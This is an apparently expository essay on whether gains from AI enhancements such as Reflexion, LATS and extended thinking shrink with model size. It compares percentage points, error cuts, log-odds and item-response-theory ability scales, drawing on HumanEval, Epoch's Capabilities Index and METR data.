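Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, which scored 26% both with and without it, averaged over eight trials. Reflexion's gain therefore grew from StarChat-beta to GPT-3.5 on every scale, and the choice of scale affects only the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-correct in this way emerges in stronger, larger models.

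### Sampling error near the ceiling

A score p on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). Dividing by the slope p(1 − p) gives the approximate standard error of the log-odds:

SE = 1 / √(n·p(1 − p))

With 100 tasks, the standard error at a score of 50% is 5 points, or 0.20 in log-odds. At 95% it is 2.2 points, or 0.46 in log-odds, and at 99% it is 1 point, or about 1.0 in log-odds. Near the ceiling, scores become more precise in points but less precise in log-odds, because one more or one fewer failure changes the odds a lot when there are only five failures.

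A model that starts at 50% needs about 130 tasks for a gain of 0.5 in log-odds to be twice its standard error, and a model that starts at 95% needs about 870.

HumanEval has 164 problems. If all the scores are independent, the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's gains from Reflexion is 0.15 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.40, which is too uncertain to tell which model gained more. For LATS the difference is −0.47 with a standard error of 0.48. In points, the LATS difference is 23.4 with a standard error of 6.0, which is more than noise. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because the models answered the same problems, but the spread among baselines adds uncertainty that these estimates don't include. Under the same independence assumption, it would take about 690 problems to make the LATS difference in log-odds twice its standard error.

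A difference between two gains is an interaction, and statisticians usually test whether it is zero. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) develops such tests for differences in average outcomes and extends them to log-risk (the logarithm of the success rate, which turns ratios of scores into differences) and log-odds. If an interaction isn't significantly different from zero, the analyst may leave it out of the description. An analyst who did this with LATS would keep the interaction in points and drop it in log-odds. But the nonsignificant result wouldn't be good evidence that LATS helps both models equally in log-odds, because the log-odds estimates near 94% are so noisy that the test could miss even a large interaction.

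### Perfect scores

At a score of exactly 100%, calculating the odds means dividing by zero, so the log-odds are infinite, and so is the log-odds gain from any lower score. The gain in percentage points is still finite, and the error rate falls by 100%, although that may not mean much on an easy test.

A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each count, so that s successes and f failures give ln((s + ½) / (f + ½)). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard with the OpenCode scaffold and all 39 with CORE-Agent. Adding half to each count gives a gain of 2.90 in log-odds, while adding 1 gives 2.27 and adding 0.1 gives 4.46. The tasks provide no information about which constant is right, so most of the estimated gain comes from the analyst's choice. The log-odds for a perfect score also depend on the length of the test. With a constant of one half, they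 are 4.37 on 39 tasks and 7.60 on 1,000.

Reporting a lower bound on the gain is more honest. The 95% confidence interval for 39 out of 39 goes down to about 91%, where the log-odds are 2.31. The log-odds for 32 out of 39 are 1.52. If we ignore the uncertainty in the lower score, the gain is at least about 0.8 and has no upper limit.

Ceiling effects can also occur at scores below 100%. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists the scaffold CodeTree at 94.5% on HumanEval with both GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o. If two models end at the same score, the one that started lower has the larger gain on all five scales. On HumanEval+, a version with more tests per problem, the scores were 84.8% and 86.0%, so the tie on HumanEval probably came partly from its tests being too lenient to tell the models apart.

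### Log-odds with a ceiling below 100%

Log-odds are especially sensitive to faulty tasks because they stretch the scale near the top. Suppose a model can only solve a share c of the tasks. Its success rate on the solvable tasks is p / c, and the log-odds of that rate are

ln(p / (c − p))

This formula becomes the ordinary one when c = 1. The table applies it to the two invented models from the discussion of faulty tasks. With a ceiling of 100%, both models' errors fell by a third.

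| Assumed ceiling c | Gain in log-odds, small model (40% → 60%) | Gain in log-odds, large model (70% → 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 83.6% | 1.02 | 1.46 |

The verdict changes at a ceiling of 88%. Above that the small model gains more, and below it the large one does.

When models score higher, far fewer faulty tasks are enough to reverse the comparison. With the 2023 figures, LATS raised GPT-4's log-odds by 1.50 and GPT-3.5's by 1.97. If five of HumanEval's 164 problems had been impossible to solve fairly, the corrected gains would have been 2.13 for GPT-4 and 2.17 for GPT-3.5. With six such problems, GPT-4's gain would have been larger, at 2.37 against 2.22. So LATS helped GPT-4 less in log-odds only if HumanEval had almost no faulty problems.

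The correction needs an estimate of c, and near the ceiling a small error in c changes the result a lot. A score of 80% has corrected log-odds of 3.10 if the ceiling is 83.6%, 2.77 if it is 85%, and 3.69 if it is 82%. The correction also increases the standard error, to 1 / √(n·p(1 − p/c)). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks with a ceiling of 83.6%, the standard error is 0.24 instead of 0.11. If a model scores above c, for example because it has memorized solutions, the corrected log-odds are undefined.

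Guessing requires a similar correction at the bottom of the scale. If random guessing gives a score of g, the corrected log-odds are ln((p − g) / (c − p)). On a four-option test, a model that can answer 2.3% of the questions and guesses on the rest scores about 26.7%, and one that can answer 6.7% scores about 30.0%. The gain from the first to the second is 0.16 in ordinary log-odds and 1.12 in corrected log-odds. Without the correction, a weak model's gain on a multiple-choice test can look several times smaller than it is.

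### Which scale to use by default

Percentage points are the easiest scale to understand and the most directly useful. If a company has 1,000 programming tasks like HumanEval's, Reflexion would let GPT-3.5 finish about 200 more of them and GPT-4 about 120 more, and that difference doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Points are also defined at 0% and 100%, and their sampling error is small near the ceiling. Their main weakness is that the size of a gain depends largely on the benchmark's mix of difficulties. Muennighoff and colleagues found HumanEval close to saturation for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored only 47.0% on their version of the same Python problems, where the model has to repair a bug instead of writing the program. An enhancement would have far more room to add points there. Points are suitable for judging whether an enhancement is worth less to a user of the larger model, but they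 are a bad default for judging whether it improves the model's ability less.

The ratio of scores makes sense near the floor. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts and a scaffold raises this to 4%, someone who can easily retry needs a quarter as many attempts on average, which isn't clear from a gain of "3 points". Some evidence also suggests that this scale suits comparisons between model sizes. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, using the average logarithm of the pass rate on each problem. The predictions were accurate on most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method worked only on problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, and it predicted the effect of training, so it doesn't show that enhancements multiply scores by a constant.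 The ratio is a poor default for measuring gains because it can't exceed 1 / p₀. A model at 80% can gain at most a factor of 1.25, while one at 20% can gain a factor of 5.

The error cut suits uses where failures cost money. If a person has to find and repair every mistake, halving the errors halves the work, whether the model started at 60% or at 96%. The cut can still reach 100% for a strong model, so a high baseline doesn't necessarily make the gain small. Near the floor, however, it is almost the same as the gain in points, so going from 1% to 4% is an error cut of 3%. It is also asymmetric. A scaffold that takes a model from 85% to 95% removes 67% of its errors, while one that takes it from 95% to 85% increases them by 200%, so averaging error cuts over several benchmarks gives too much weight to the losses. In log-odds these two changes are +1.21 and −1.21. The error cut also favours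 strong models if the underlying effect is constant in log-odds.

People who want one scale for everything usually choose log-odds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use them to compare scaffolds across benchmarks, arguing that a one-point improvement from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in capability than one in the middle of the scale. In log-odds, it counts for 4.8 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. But log-odds also give a gain from 5% to 6% the same weight as one from 94% to 95%, and saturation near 100% doesn't justify the extra weight near 0%. Whether the extra weight is right at either end depends on how ability relates to the chance of solving a task, which item response theory tries to model.

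The log-odds of an average score also differ from the average of the log-odds on individual tasks. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, and an enhancement adds exactly 1 to its log-odds on every task. Its success rates rise to 23.2% and 96.1%, so its score rises from 50% to 59.6%, a gain of 0.39 in log-odds. On a benchmark where it solves every task 50% of the time, the same enhancement gives a gain of 1. So the log-odds gain calculated from a total score still depends on the benchmark's mix of difficulties, and a model whose tasks are mostly either very easy or very hard for it will seem to gain less than a model with many borderline tasks.

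The relative reduction in error rate and the change in log-odds are a reasonable default for judging whether gains shrink with model size, with percentage points included to show the practical effect. If the first two disagree, as they do for Reflexion with GPT-4's baseline at 82%, the data support only a claim about one named scale. The most useful thing a study can publish is the number of tasks each model solved and failed with and without the enhancement, because readers can then calculate the gain on every scale, estimate its uncertainty, and substitute another ceiling or baseline. Lifland and colleagues also converted the HumanEval gains into training compute, using a curve fitted to other models' scores.

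## When a change of scale can reverse the verdict and when it cannot

From a baseline of 79%, GPT-4 gained fewer percentage points from Reflexion than GPT-3.5 did, but more log-odds. Whether two scales can disagree like this depends only on the order of the four scores (each model's with and without Reflexion), so a reader can check for it without trying scales one by one.

A scale here means any rule that assigns higher numbers to higher scores, so there are infinitely many. Percentage points use the score p itself. The ratio of scores ranks gains in the same order as differences in ln p, and the error cut ranks them in the same order as differences in −ln(1 − p). Log-odds are the sum of ln p and −ln(1 − p).

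### Removable interactions

Psychologists met this problem when they compared how fast people forget. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which one group recalls more than another after both 5 and 20 seconds, and loses less in between. These scores do not establish that the first group forgets more slowly, because recall is only an indicator of how much information people have stored. Loftus drew four curves that could relate recall to stored information, one straight and three that flatten towards the top. With the same recall scores, the first group's information fades more slowly than the second's on two of the curves, at the same rate on another, and faster on the last.

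Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the separate effects add up. For an enhancement, every model would then gain the same amount on the new scale. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km trip. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal gains in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14.

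Wagenmakers and colleagues also checked whether psychologists knew about this. They found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of one journal, and only four were interactions that no transformation can remove. Another 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline because one of the effects seemed to be zero. They classified about half of the 66 from plots, since the articles didn't report the necessary tests. Of 100 students and staff who filled in a questionnaire, four recognised a removable interaction.

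### The interval test

Each model's gain spans an interval from its score without the enhancement to its score with it. Model A's score rises from a₀ to a₁ and model B's from b₀ to b₁, and B starts ahead (a₀ < b₀).

If B also finishes ahead (a₁ < b₁), the intervals are staggered. Any part that both intervals cover adds the same amount to both gains on every scale, so the comparison depends on the part at the bottom that only A covers and the part at the top that only B covers. A scale only has to preserve order, so it can stretch either of these parts by any amount. Some scales therefore make A's gain larger, some make B's larger, and some make the two equal.

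If A catches up or overtakes (a₁ ≥ b₁), B's interval lies inside A's. For any scale f, f(a₀) < f(b₀) and f(a₁) ≥ f(b₁), so

f(a₁) − f(a₀) > f(b₁) − f(b₀)

and A's gain is larger on every scale.

| | Staggered: A, 30% → 50% | Staggered: B, 90% → 96% | Nested: A, 30% → 90% | Nested: B, 50% → 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 20 | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| Ratio of scores | 1.67 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| Error cut | 29% | 60% | 86% | 60% |
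| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3.04 | 1.39 |

In the staggered pair, A gains more in points and as a ratio, while B gains more in log-odds and in errors removed. In the nested pair, A gains more on every scale in the table and would gain more on any other scale that could be added.

The HumanEval intervals are staggered for both Reflexion and LATS, whichever of GPT-4's four published baselines is used. Even perfectly precise scores would therefore not have shown that one model gained more on every scale. Agreement among familiar scales does not settle the question either. With the scores from the final LATS paper, GPT-4 gained less from LATS on every scale in the table, but the intervals are still staggered, so a scale that stretched the top more than log-odds do would reverse the result.

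Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend Loftus's argument to a general rule that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. For four benchmark scores, the three effects are the stronger model's average lead, the average gain from the enhancement, and half the difference between the two models' gains. For LATS with the 2023 figures, these are 19.2, 27.1 and 11.7 points. The third effect is the smallest, which happens exactly when both models improve and the stronger one stays ahead.

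### A constant gain on some scale

The same freedom exists with any number of models. In this invented example, the gains in points follow no pattern, but all four models gain exactly 1 on a suitably chosen scale.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the enhancement | 20% | 40% | 48% | 70% |
| Score with it | 45% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Points gained | 25 | 10 | 32 | 15 |
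| New scale, without | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| New scale, with | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

All eight scores keep their order on the new scale, so it is as legitimate, mathematically, as log-odds.

To see that this always works, let h(p) be the enhanced score of a model that scores p without the enhancement. Suppose the enhancement helps every model, so h(p) > p, and keeps their order, so h is increasing. With a finite set of models, one can draw a continuous curve h through the measured pairs. The scale φ has to satisfy

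φ(h(p)) = φ(p) + 1

which is Abel's functional equation, named after the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel. Pick any starting score and give it the value 0. Its enhanced score then gets the value 1, and any rising curve will do for the scores in between. The equation fixes everything else. Applying h to the scores between 0 and 1 on the new scale gives the scores between 1 and 2, applying it again gives those between 2 and 3, and running h backwards fills in the scale below 0. Berrington de González and Cox state a close relative of this result for medical trials. If the distributions of an outcome with and without a treatment don't cross, some transformation turns the treatment into a constant shift.

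The construction fails at any score that the enhancement leaves unchanged, because the equation would require φ(p) = φ(p) + 1. *Homeomorphisms group of normed vector space* (2010) excludes such fixed points for much more general mappings. A perfect score is a fixed point, since no enhancement can raise it. If an enhancement helps at every score below 100%, a scale on which its gain is constant must go to infinity at 100%, as log-odds do.

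If all models gain the same amount on a scale φ, it is easy to construct other scales on which gains grow or shrink with model strength. On the scale 2^φ, models A to D gain 1, 1.5, 2.6 and 4, so the strongest model gains four times as much as the weakest. On the scale −2^(−φ), they gain 0.50, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.125, so the strongest model gains a quarter as much as the weakest.

Saying that the gain is constant on some scale therefore means only that the enhancement helped every model and kept their order. A fifth model that also improved and kept its place would fit too, after an adjustment to the scale. The claim is more informative only if the scale was justified without using these gains.

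### Several enhancements on one scale

Requiring a single scale to equalize the gains across models for several enhancements is more restrictive than requiring it for one, but two models are still too few to test it. For example, one scale that keeps all six HumanEval scores in order maps GPT-3.5's scores (48.1% alone, 68.1% with Reflexion, 86.9% with LATS) to 0, 1 and 2.5, and GPT-4's (79%, 91.0%, 94.4%) to 2, 3 and 4.5. On this scale, Reflexion adds 1 to each model and LATS adds 2.5.

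With three models and three setups, the scores can rule out any such scale, even if no setup harms any model and the models rank the same in every setup. Loftus gives a made-up table of this kind, relabeled here with models and scaffolds.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Plain scaffold | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Elaborate scaffold | 50% | 70% | 90% |

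For these results, no scale makes each scaffold's gain the same for every model. Suppose one did, with the plain scaffold adding u and the elaborate one adding a further v. Model A with the plain scaffold beats model B without one (45% against 35%), so u is larger than B's lead over A without scaffolds. Model B with the elaborate scaffold beats model C with the plain one (70% against 65%), so v is larger than C's lead over B without scaffolds. Then u + v is larger than C's lead over A, so A with the elaborate scaffold should beat C without one. But A scores 50% and C scores 55%, which violates the condition measurement theorists call double cancellation.

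If C had scored 40% without a scaffold, there would be a scale on which the gains are equal across models. On one such scale, the three rows would be 0, 2, 3; 4, 6, 7; and 6, 8, 9.

According to *Transformations Which Render Curves Parallel* (Levine, 1968), any two scales that make a whole set of curves parallel differ, under general conditions, only in their unit and zero point. Finding one scale on which each of many enhancements adds a constant amount across many models would therefore be a substantial result, unlike finding such a scale for a single enhancement.

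### Findings that no rescaling removes

If an enhancement raises one model's score and lowers another's, the gains have opposite signs on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example of effects that no transformation of risk can make equal. In a large British study, one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67).

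When two models change order, as in rank changes between scaffolds, the one that came from behind has the larger gain on every scale, again by the interval test. Even if the weaker model only catches up, the stronger one has gained less on every scale. The opposite finding is harder to establish, because the stronger model gained more on every scale only if the weaker one gained nothing or got worse, or if the two started with equal scores.

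StarChat-beta, a weaker model, scored 26% with and without Reflexion. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on an effect being exactly zero, which a non-significant test can't establish. If Reflexion really helped StarChat-beta by half a point, some scale would make its gain as large as GPT-3.5's.

A gain of zero between two perfect scores is worse evidence still, and Loftus excludes scores of exactly 0% and 100% from his argument.

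Noise can make either kind of reversal appear where there is none. If an enhancement truly raises a model from 95% to 96%, the measured score will still fall about 30% of the time in independent runs on 100 tasks. If ten models all have this true gain, at least one will appear to be harmed in about 97% of such studies. Noise can just as easily make models appear to change order, because enhancements often push scores together near the top. Two models whose true enhanced scores are 90% and 92% will come out in the wrong order on 100 tasks about a quarter of the time.

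Berrington de González and Cox recommend a formal test of whether chance could explain a reversal. Showing that an enhancement helps one model and harms another requires both effects to be distinguishable from zero. Showing that two models change order requires the same of the lead each one holds. A significant difference between the two gains is not enough. Dunn and Anderson (2024) wrote in *The monotonic linear model* that no statistical procedure existed for deciding whether, and how far, an interaction is removable by a change of scale, and they presented one.

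### Whether the question is empty

If a suitable scale can reverse almost any verdict, the question "do gains shrink with model size?" has no answer until the speaker names a scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, make a similar complaint about psychological theories, which often predict an interaction without giving the details needed to test it. Still, accepting only reversals as real interactions would be too strict, because, as Berrington de González and Cox warn, researchers would overlook important ones.

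Sometimes the purpose of an analysis determines which scale to use. In one of their examples, a study of lung cancer and asbestos exposure, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7 among people without asbestos exposure and by only 4.2 among exposed people. In absolute terms, it added 20.7 times the baseline risk for the unexposed and 32.9 times for the exposed, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data don't determine which description reflects the biology. But the researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking, which depends on how many cancers it would prevent. They therefore used absolute risk, and concluded that the programme wasn't needed. A company deciding whether to pay for a scaffold should use percentage points for the same reason.

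Claims about ability require a theory that relates test scores to ability. Item response theory, for example, supplies an ability scale, and researchers can then check on new data whether an enhancement's gain is constant on that scale. This check can fail, unlike a search for whichever scale makes the gain constant. The result still applies only to the theory's own scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that reaction times may reflect how efficiently a person processes information, which may depend on how fast neurons fire, and an effect that is constant at one of these levels can vary at another.

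Suppose we know only that scores flatten as ability rises, so that each further unit of ability adds fewer points. Loftus shows that, under this assumption, if a stronger group gains more points than a weaker one, it also gains more ability. For example, a model that goes from 75% to 90% gains more ability than one that goes from 60% to 70%, regardless of exactly how the curve flattens. If the stronger model gains fewer points, we can't tell which model gained more ability. The assumption is plausible near the ceiling but wrong near the floor, where an S-shaped curve gets steeper.

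Researchers can also avoid this ambiguity by matching, which Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend. The experimenter adjusts the conditions until both groups start from the same score. With AI models, one could lower the larger model's reasoning effort until the two models score the same without the enhancement. Because they start from the same score, whichever model scores higher with the enhancement has gained more on every scale. However, the result applies to the larger model at reduced effort, and that model may gain a different amount at full effort. The researcher should also match the models on separate runs from those used to measure the gains, so that a lucky baseline doesn't distort the comparison.

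## Measuring ability instead of score

Item response theory works with single answers instead of total scores. Its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item (one question or task) a difficulty b. The log-odds of a correct answer are the difference between the two:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves that item half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) can't be observed directly, so software estimates them from many test-takers' right and wrong answers on overlapping items. It searches for the values that make those answers most likely. Analysts can treat an enhanced model as a separate test-taker, and the gain is then its ability minus the ability of the same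 model without the enhancement.

### What log-odds mean in the Rasch model

Suppose an enhancement raises a model's ability from 0 to 1.

| | Easy item (b = −2) | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without it | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Success rate with it | 95.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Points gained | 7.2 | 23.1 | 15.0 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gains three times as many points on the medium item as on the easy one, but its log-odds rise by 1 on all three items because the difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The log-odds of any other model whose ability rose by one unit would also rise by 1 on each item, whatever its starting ability.

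The Rasch model can be tested against data. If it holds, an enhancement that adds 1 to a model's log-odds on the easy items must also add 1 on the hard items. Gains of 1.0 on the easy items and 0.3 on the hard items are evidence that the Rasch model is wrong for those tasks. Log-odds are a good scale for ability only on tasks that pass this check. Percentage points can't be checked this way, since nobody expects the gain in points to be the same on every item.

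One common reason for failure is that some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a discrimination a:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

One more unit of ability now adds *a* to the log-odds of success. Starting from 50%, it raises the success rate to 88% on an item with *a* = 2 and to 62% on an item with *a* = 0.5. The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has *a* = 1.

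On any single item, a one-unit rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds for every model, so comparing a small and a large model on the same item remains fair. Comparing gains between benchmarks is harder because their items can differ in discrimination. An enhancement that adds 1.5 to the log-odds on items with a discrimination of 2 raises ability by 0.75, while one that adds 1 on items with a discrimination of 1 raises it by 1.

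The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 / √(Σ a²p(1 − p)), summed over the items. Very easy and very hard items add almost nothing to the sum. Perfect scores and scores of zero give no finite estimate, so EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, left out candidates with those scores when it fitted the Rasch model to one of its language tests.

### A benchmark with easy and hard items

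The log-odds of a total score depend on the benchmark's mix of difficulties, which can make equal gains in ability look unequal. For example, if a benchmark obeys the Rasch model and has half its items at difficulty −3 and half at +3, an enhancement that adds one unit of ability to each of six models can raise the log-odds of their scores by different amounts.

| Ability without the enhancement | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
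|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without it | 25.1% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 55.1% | 63.1% |
| Score with it | 36.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| Points gained | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Gain in the log-odds of the score | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Every model gains 1 in log-odds on every item. But a study of only the three weakest models would find that the gain in score shrinks with ability, while a study of only the three strongest would find that it grows. The model at ability 0 already solves 95% of the easy items and only 5% of the hard ones, so extra ability changes few of its answers.

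There is a simple formula for the distortion. For a small gain in ability, the log-odds of the average score rise by this fraction of it:

1 − Var(p) / [P(1 − P)]

Here P is the average score and Var(p) is the variance of the model's success rates across items. If all items are equally hard, the variance is zero and the fraction is 1. At ability 0 in the example, the variance is 0.205 and P(1 − P) is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.18. Under the Rasch model, the gain in the log-odds of a total score is therefore never larger than the gain in ability, and the shortfall differs between models.

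This is another reason to doubt the HumanEval comparison. On the 2023 figures, LATS added 0.47 less to GPT-4's log-odds than to GPT-3.5's, and HumanEval's mix of easy and hard problems might account for some or all of that difference. Results for each problem would show whether it does, because the gains could then be computed separately for problems of similar difficulty. In the example, computing them this way gives the true gain of 1 on both halves.

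### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that model m scores on benchmark b

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α_b is the benchmark's slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

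The slope mostly reflects how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. A wide spread makes the score rise slowly with capability. The formula assumes a smooth S-curve, which fits many benchmarks reasonably well but would fit the half-easy, half-hard example badly, because its score barely changes at intermediate capability. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish item-level results. They note that using averages also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

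The scores alone don't determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, or roughly 0.04 in log-odds on WinoGrande.

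Epoch AI published scores on three mathematics benchmarks alongside the index values, and these scores make the values easier to interpret. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME has problems in the style of an American high-school competition. The FrontierMath scores cover Tiers 1–3 and predate the 2026 corrections.

| AI model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
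| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 142.0 | – | 78% | 19% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

The 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 80 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME and 24 on FrontierMath. GSM8K can separate the two Llama models but barely distinguishes models above GPT-4, because its curve is nearly flat there. Harder benchmarks distinguish those models, and models with scores on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. No single benchmark has to cover the whole range, so the index can keep rising after GSM8K saturates.

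The links are weaker at the ends of the scale. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are. In a 2026 table from Epoch AI, the 90% interval is 3 points wide for o3, 6 points for Claude Fable 5, and 39 points for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak 2023 model.

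The index can also measure, at least crudely, the gain from an enhancement. Anthropic's Claude models can run with "extended thinking", in which the same model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 136.3 to 140.2, a gain of 3.9 points, and the higher-tier Claude Opus 4.1 from 138.6 to 140.6, a gain of 2.0. On OTIS Mock AIME, Sonnet went from 29% to 71% and Opus from 40% to 69%. Opus's range lies inside Sonnet's, so Sonnet gained more on that benchmark on any scale that preserves the order of scores, although its final lead of two percentage points is small enough to be noise. The two models also had different limits on the length of their reasoning. The difference of about two index points between their gains is hard to trust because Epoch's later table puts Opus 4.1 at 144.4, almost four points above its score with thinking in the earlier data.

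Epoch AI finds that the field's best index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering). The best models without such training have improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Another Epoch AI analysis, which split the data at April 2024, found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

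### Whether gains have moved to harder tasks

A single rising number may hide a change in the kinds of task on which models are improving. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in METR's results for about 33 models, from GPT-2 to models of late 2025. They grouped the tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and measured how fast success rates rose before and after September 2024. They then fitted a Rasch model, in which task difficulties stay fixed and only a single ability rises over time, and calculated the rates this model predicts.

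| Time a person needs | Before (points per year) | After (points per year) | After, as the Rasch model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Before September 2024, models improved fastest on tasks of one to four minutes, and afterwards on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The Rasch model also predicts this later pattern, even though it assumes that newer models have no special talent for harder tasks. Scores had reached their ceiling on the shortest tasks, and rising ability had moved them off the floor and onto the steep part of the S-curve on the longer ones.

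Meng and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent shift is a ceiling effect. A single rising ability explains the individual rates of improvement less well than it explains which task lengths came to improve fastest. For tasks over four hours, it accounts for 12.9 of the 21 points models gained each year, leaving about 8 unexplained. For tasks of one to four minutes, it predicts 31 points a year, but models gained only 17.

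To study the unexplained part, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems that contest organisers had labelled easy, medium or hard. It has results for 66 models, which wrote each program without a scaffold. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, held that estimate fixed, and checked whether models released in September 2024 or later did better on the hard problems than it predicted.

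They did, by about 0.40 in log-odds (95% interval 0.16 to 0.67), enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. The effect is roughly 0.79 on Codeforces and 0.30 on AtCoder, the two contest sites that supply the problems. It depends heavily on OpenAI's models, though. Without them, the estimate before a small bias correction falls from 0.45 to 0.15. When Meng and colleagues treated each model family as a single observation, the interval included zero, so the effect may not extend to other families.

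Even with ten tries, the older models did not match the newer ones, which solved 27.6% of the hard problems on one try. The older models solved 3.8% on one try and 7.0% when any of ten tries counted. If the tries had been independent, ten would have given 19.6%, so these models mostly failed on the same problems repeatedly.

We can't tell from the METR data whether the unexplained 8 points a year come from the models or from their scaffolds, because evaluators almost always run new models in new scaffolds. For tasks over four hours, Meng and colleagues found only one model from after September 2024 that had run in a scaffold METR also used before then, and it wasn't a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, and its extra gain of 2.3 points a year on hard tasks was not statistically significant.

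Performance can be described as the sum of a model term, a scaffold term, an interaction between the two, and a task term. To tell whether gains shrink with model size, we need to know the interaction. If every new model comes with a new scaffold, the data can't separate the interaction from the other terms. LiveCodeBench avoids this problem only because it has no scaffolds, so it can't measure the interaction either.

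### Objections to a single ability scale

A single measure of ability could mislead if models have several abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for separate abilities in the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Using a rule he fixed in advance, he kept only one factor. But when he predicted scores on benchmarks of paid and agentic work from the other benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with tree-based methods.

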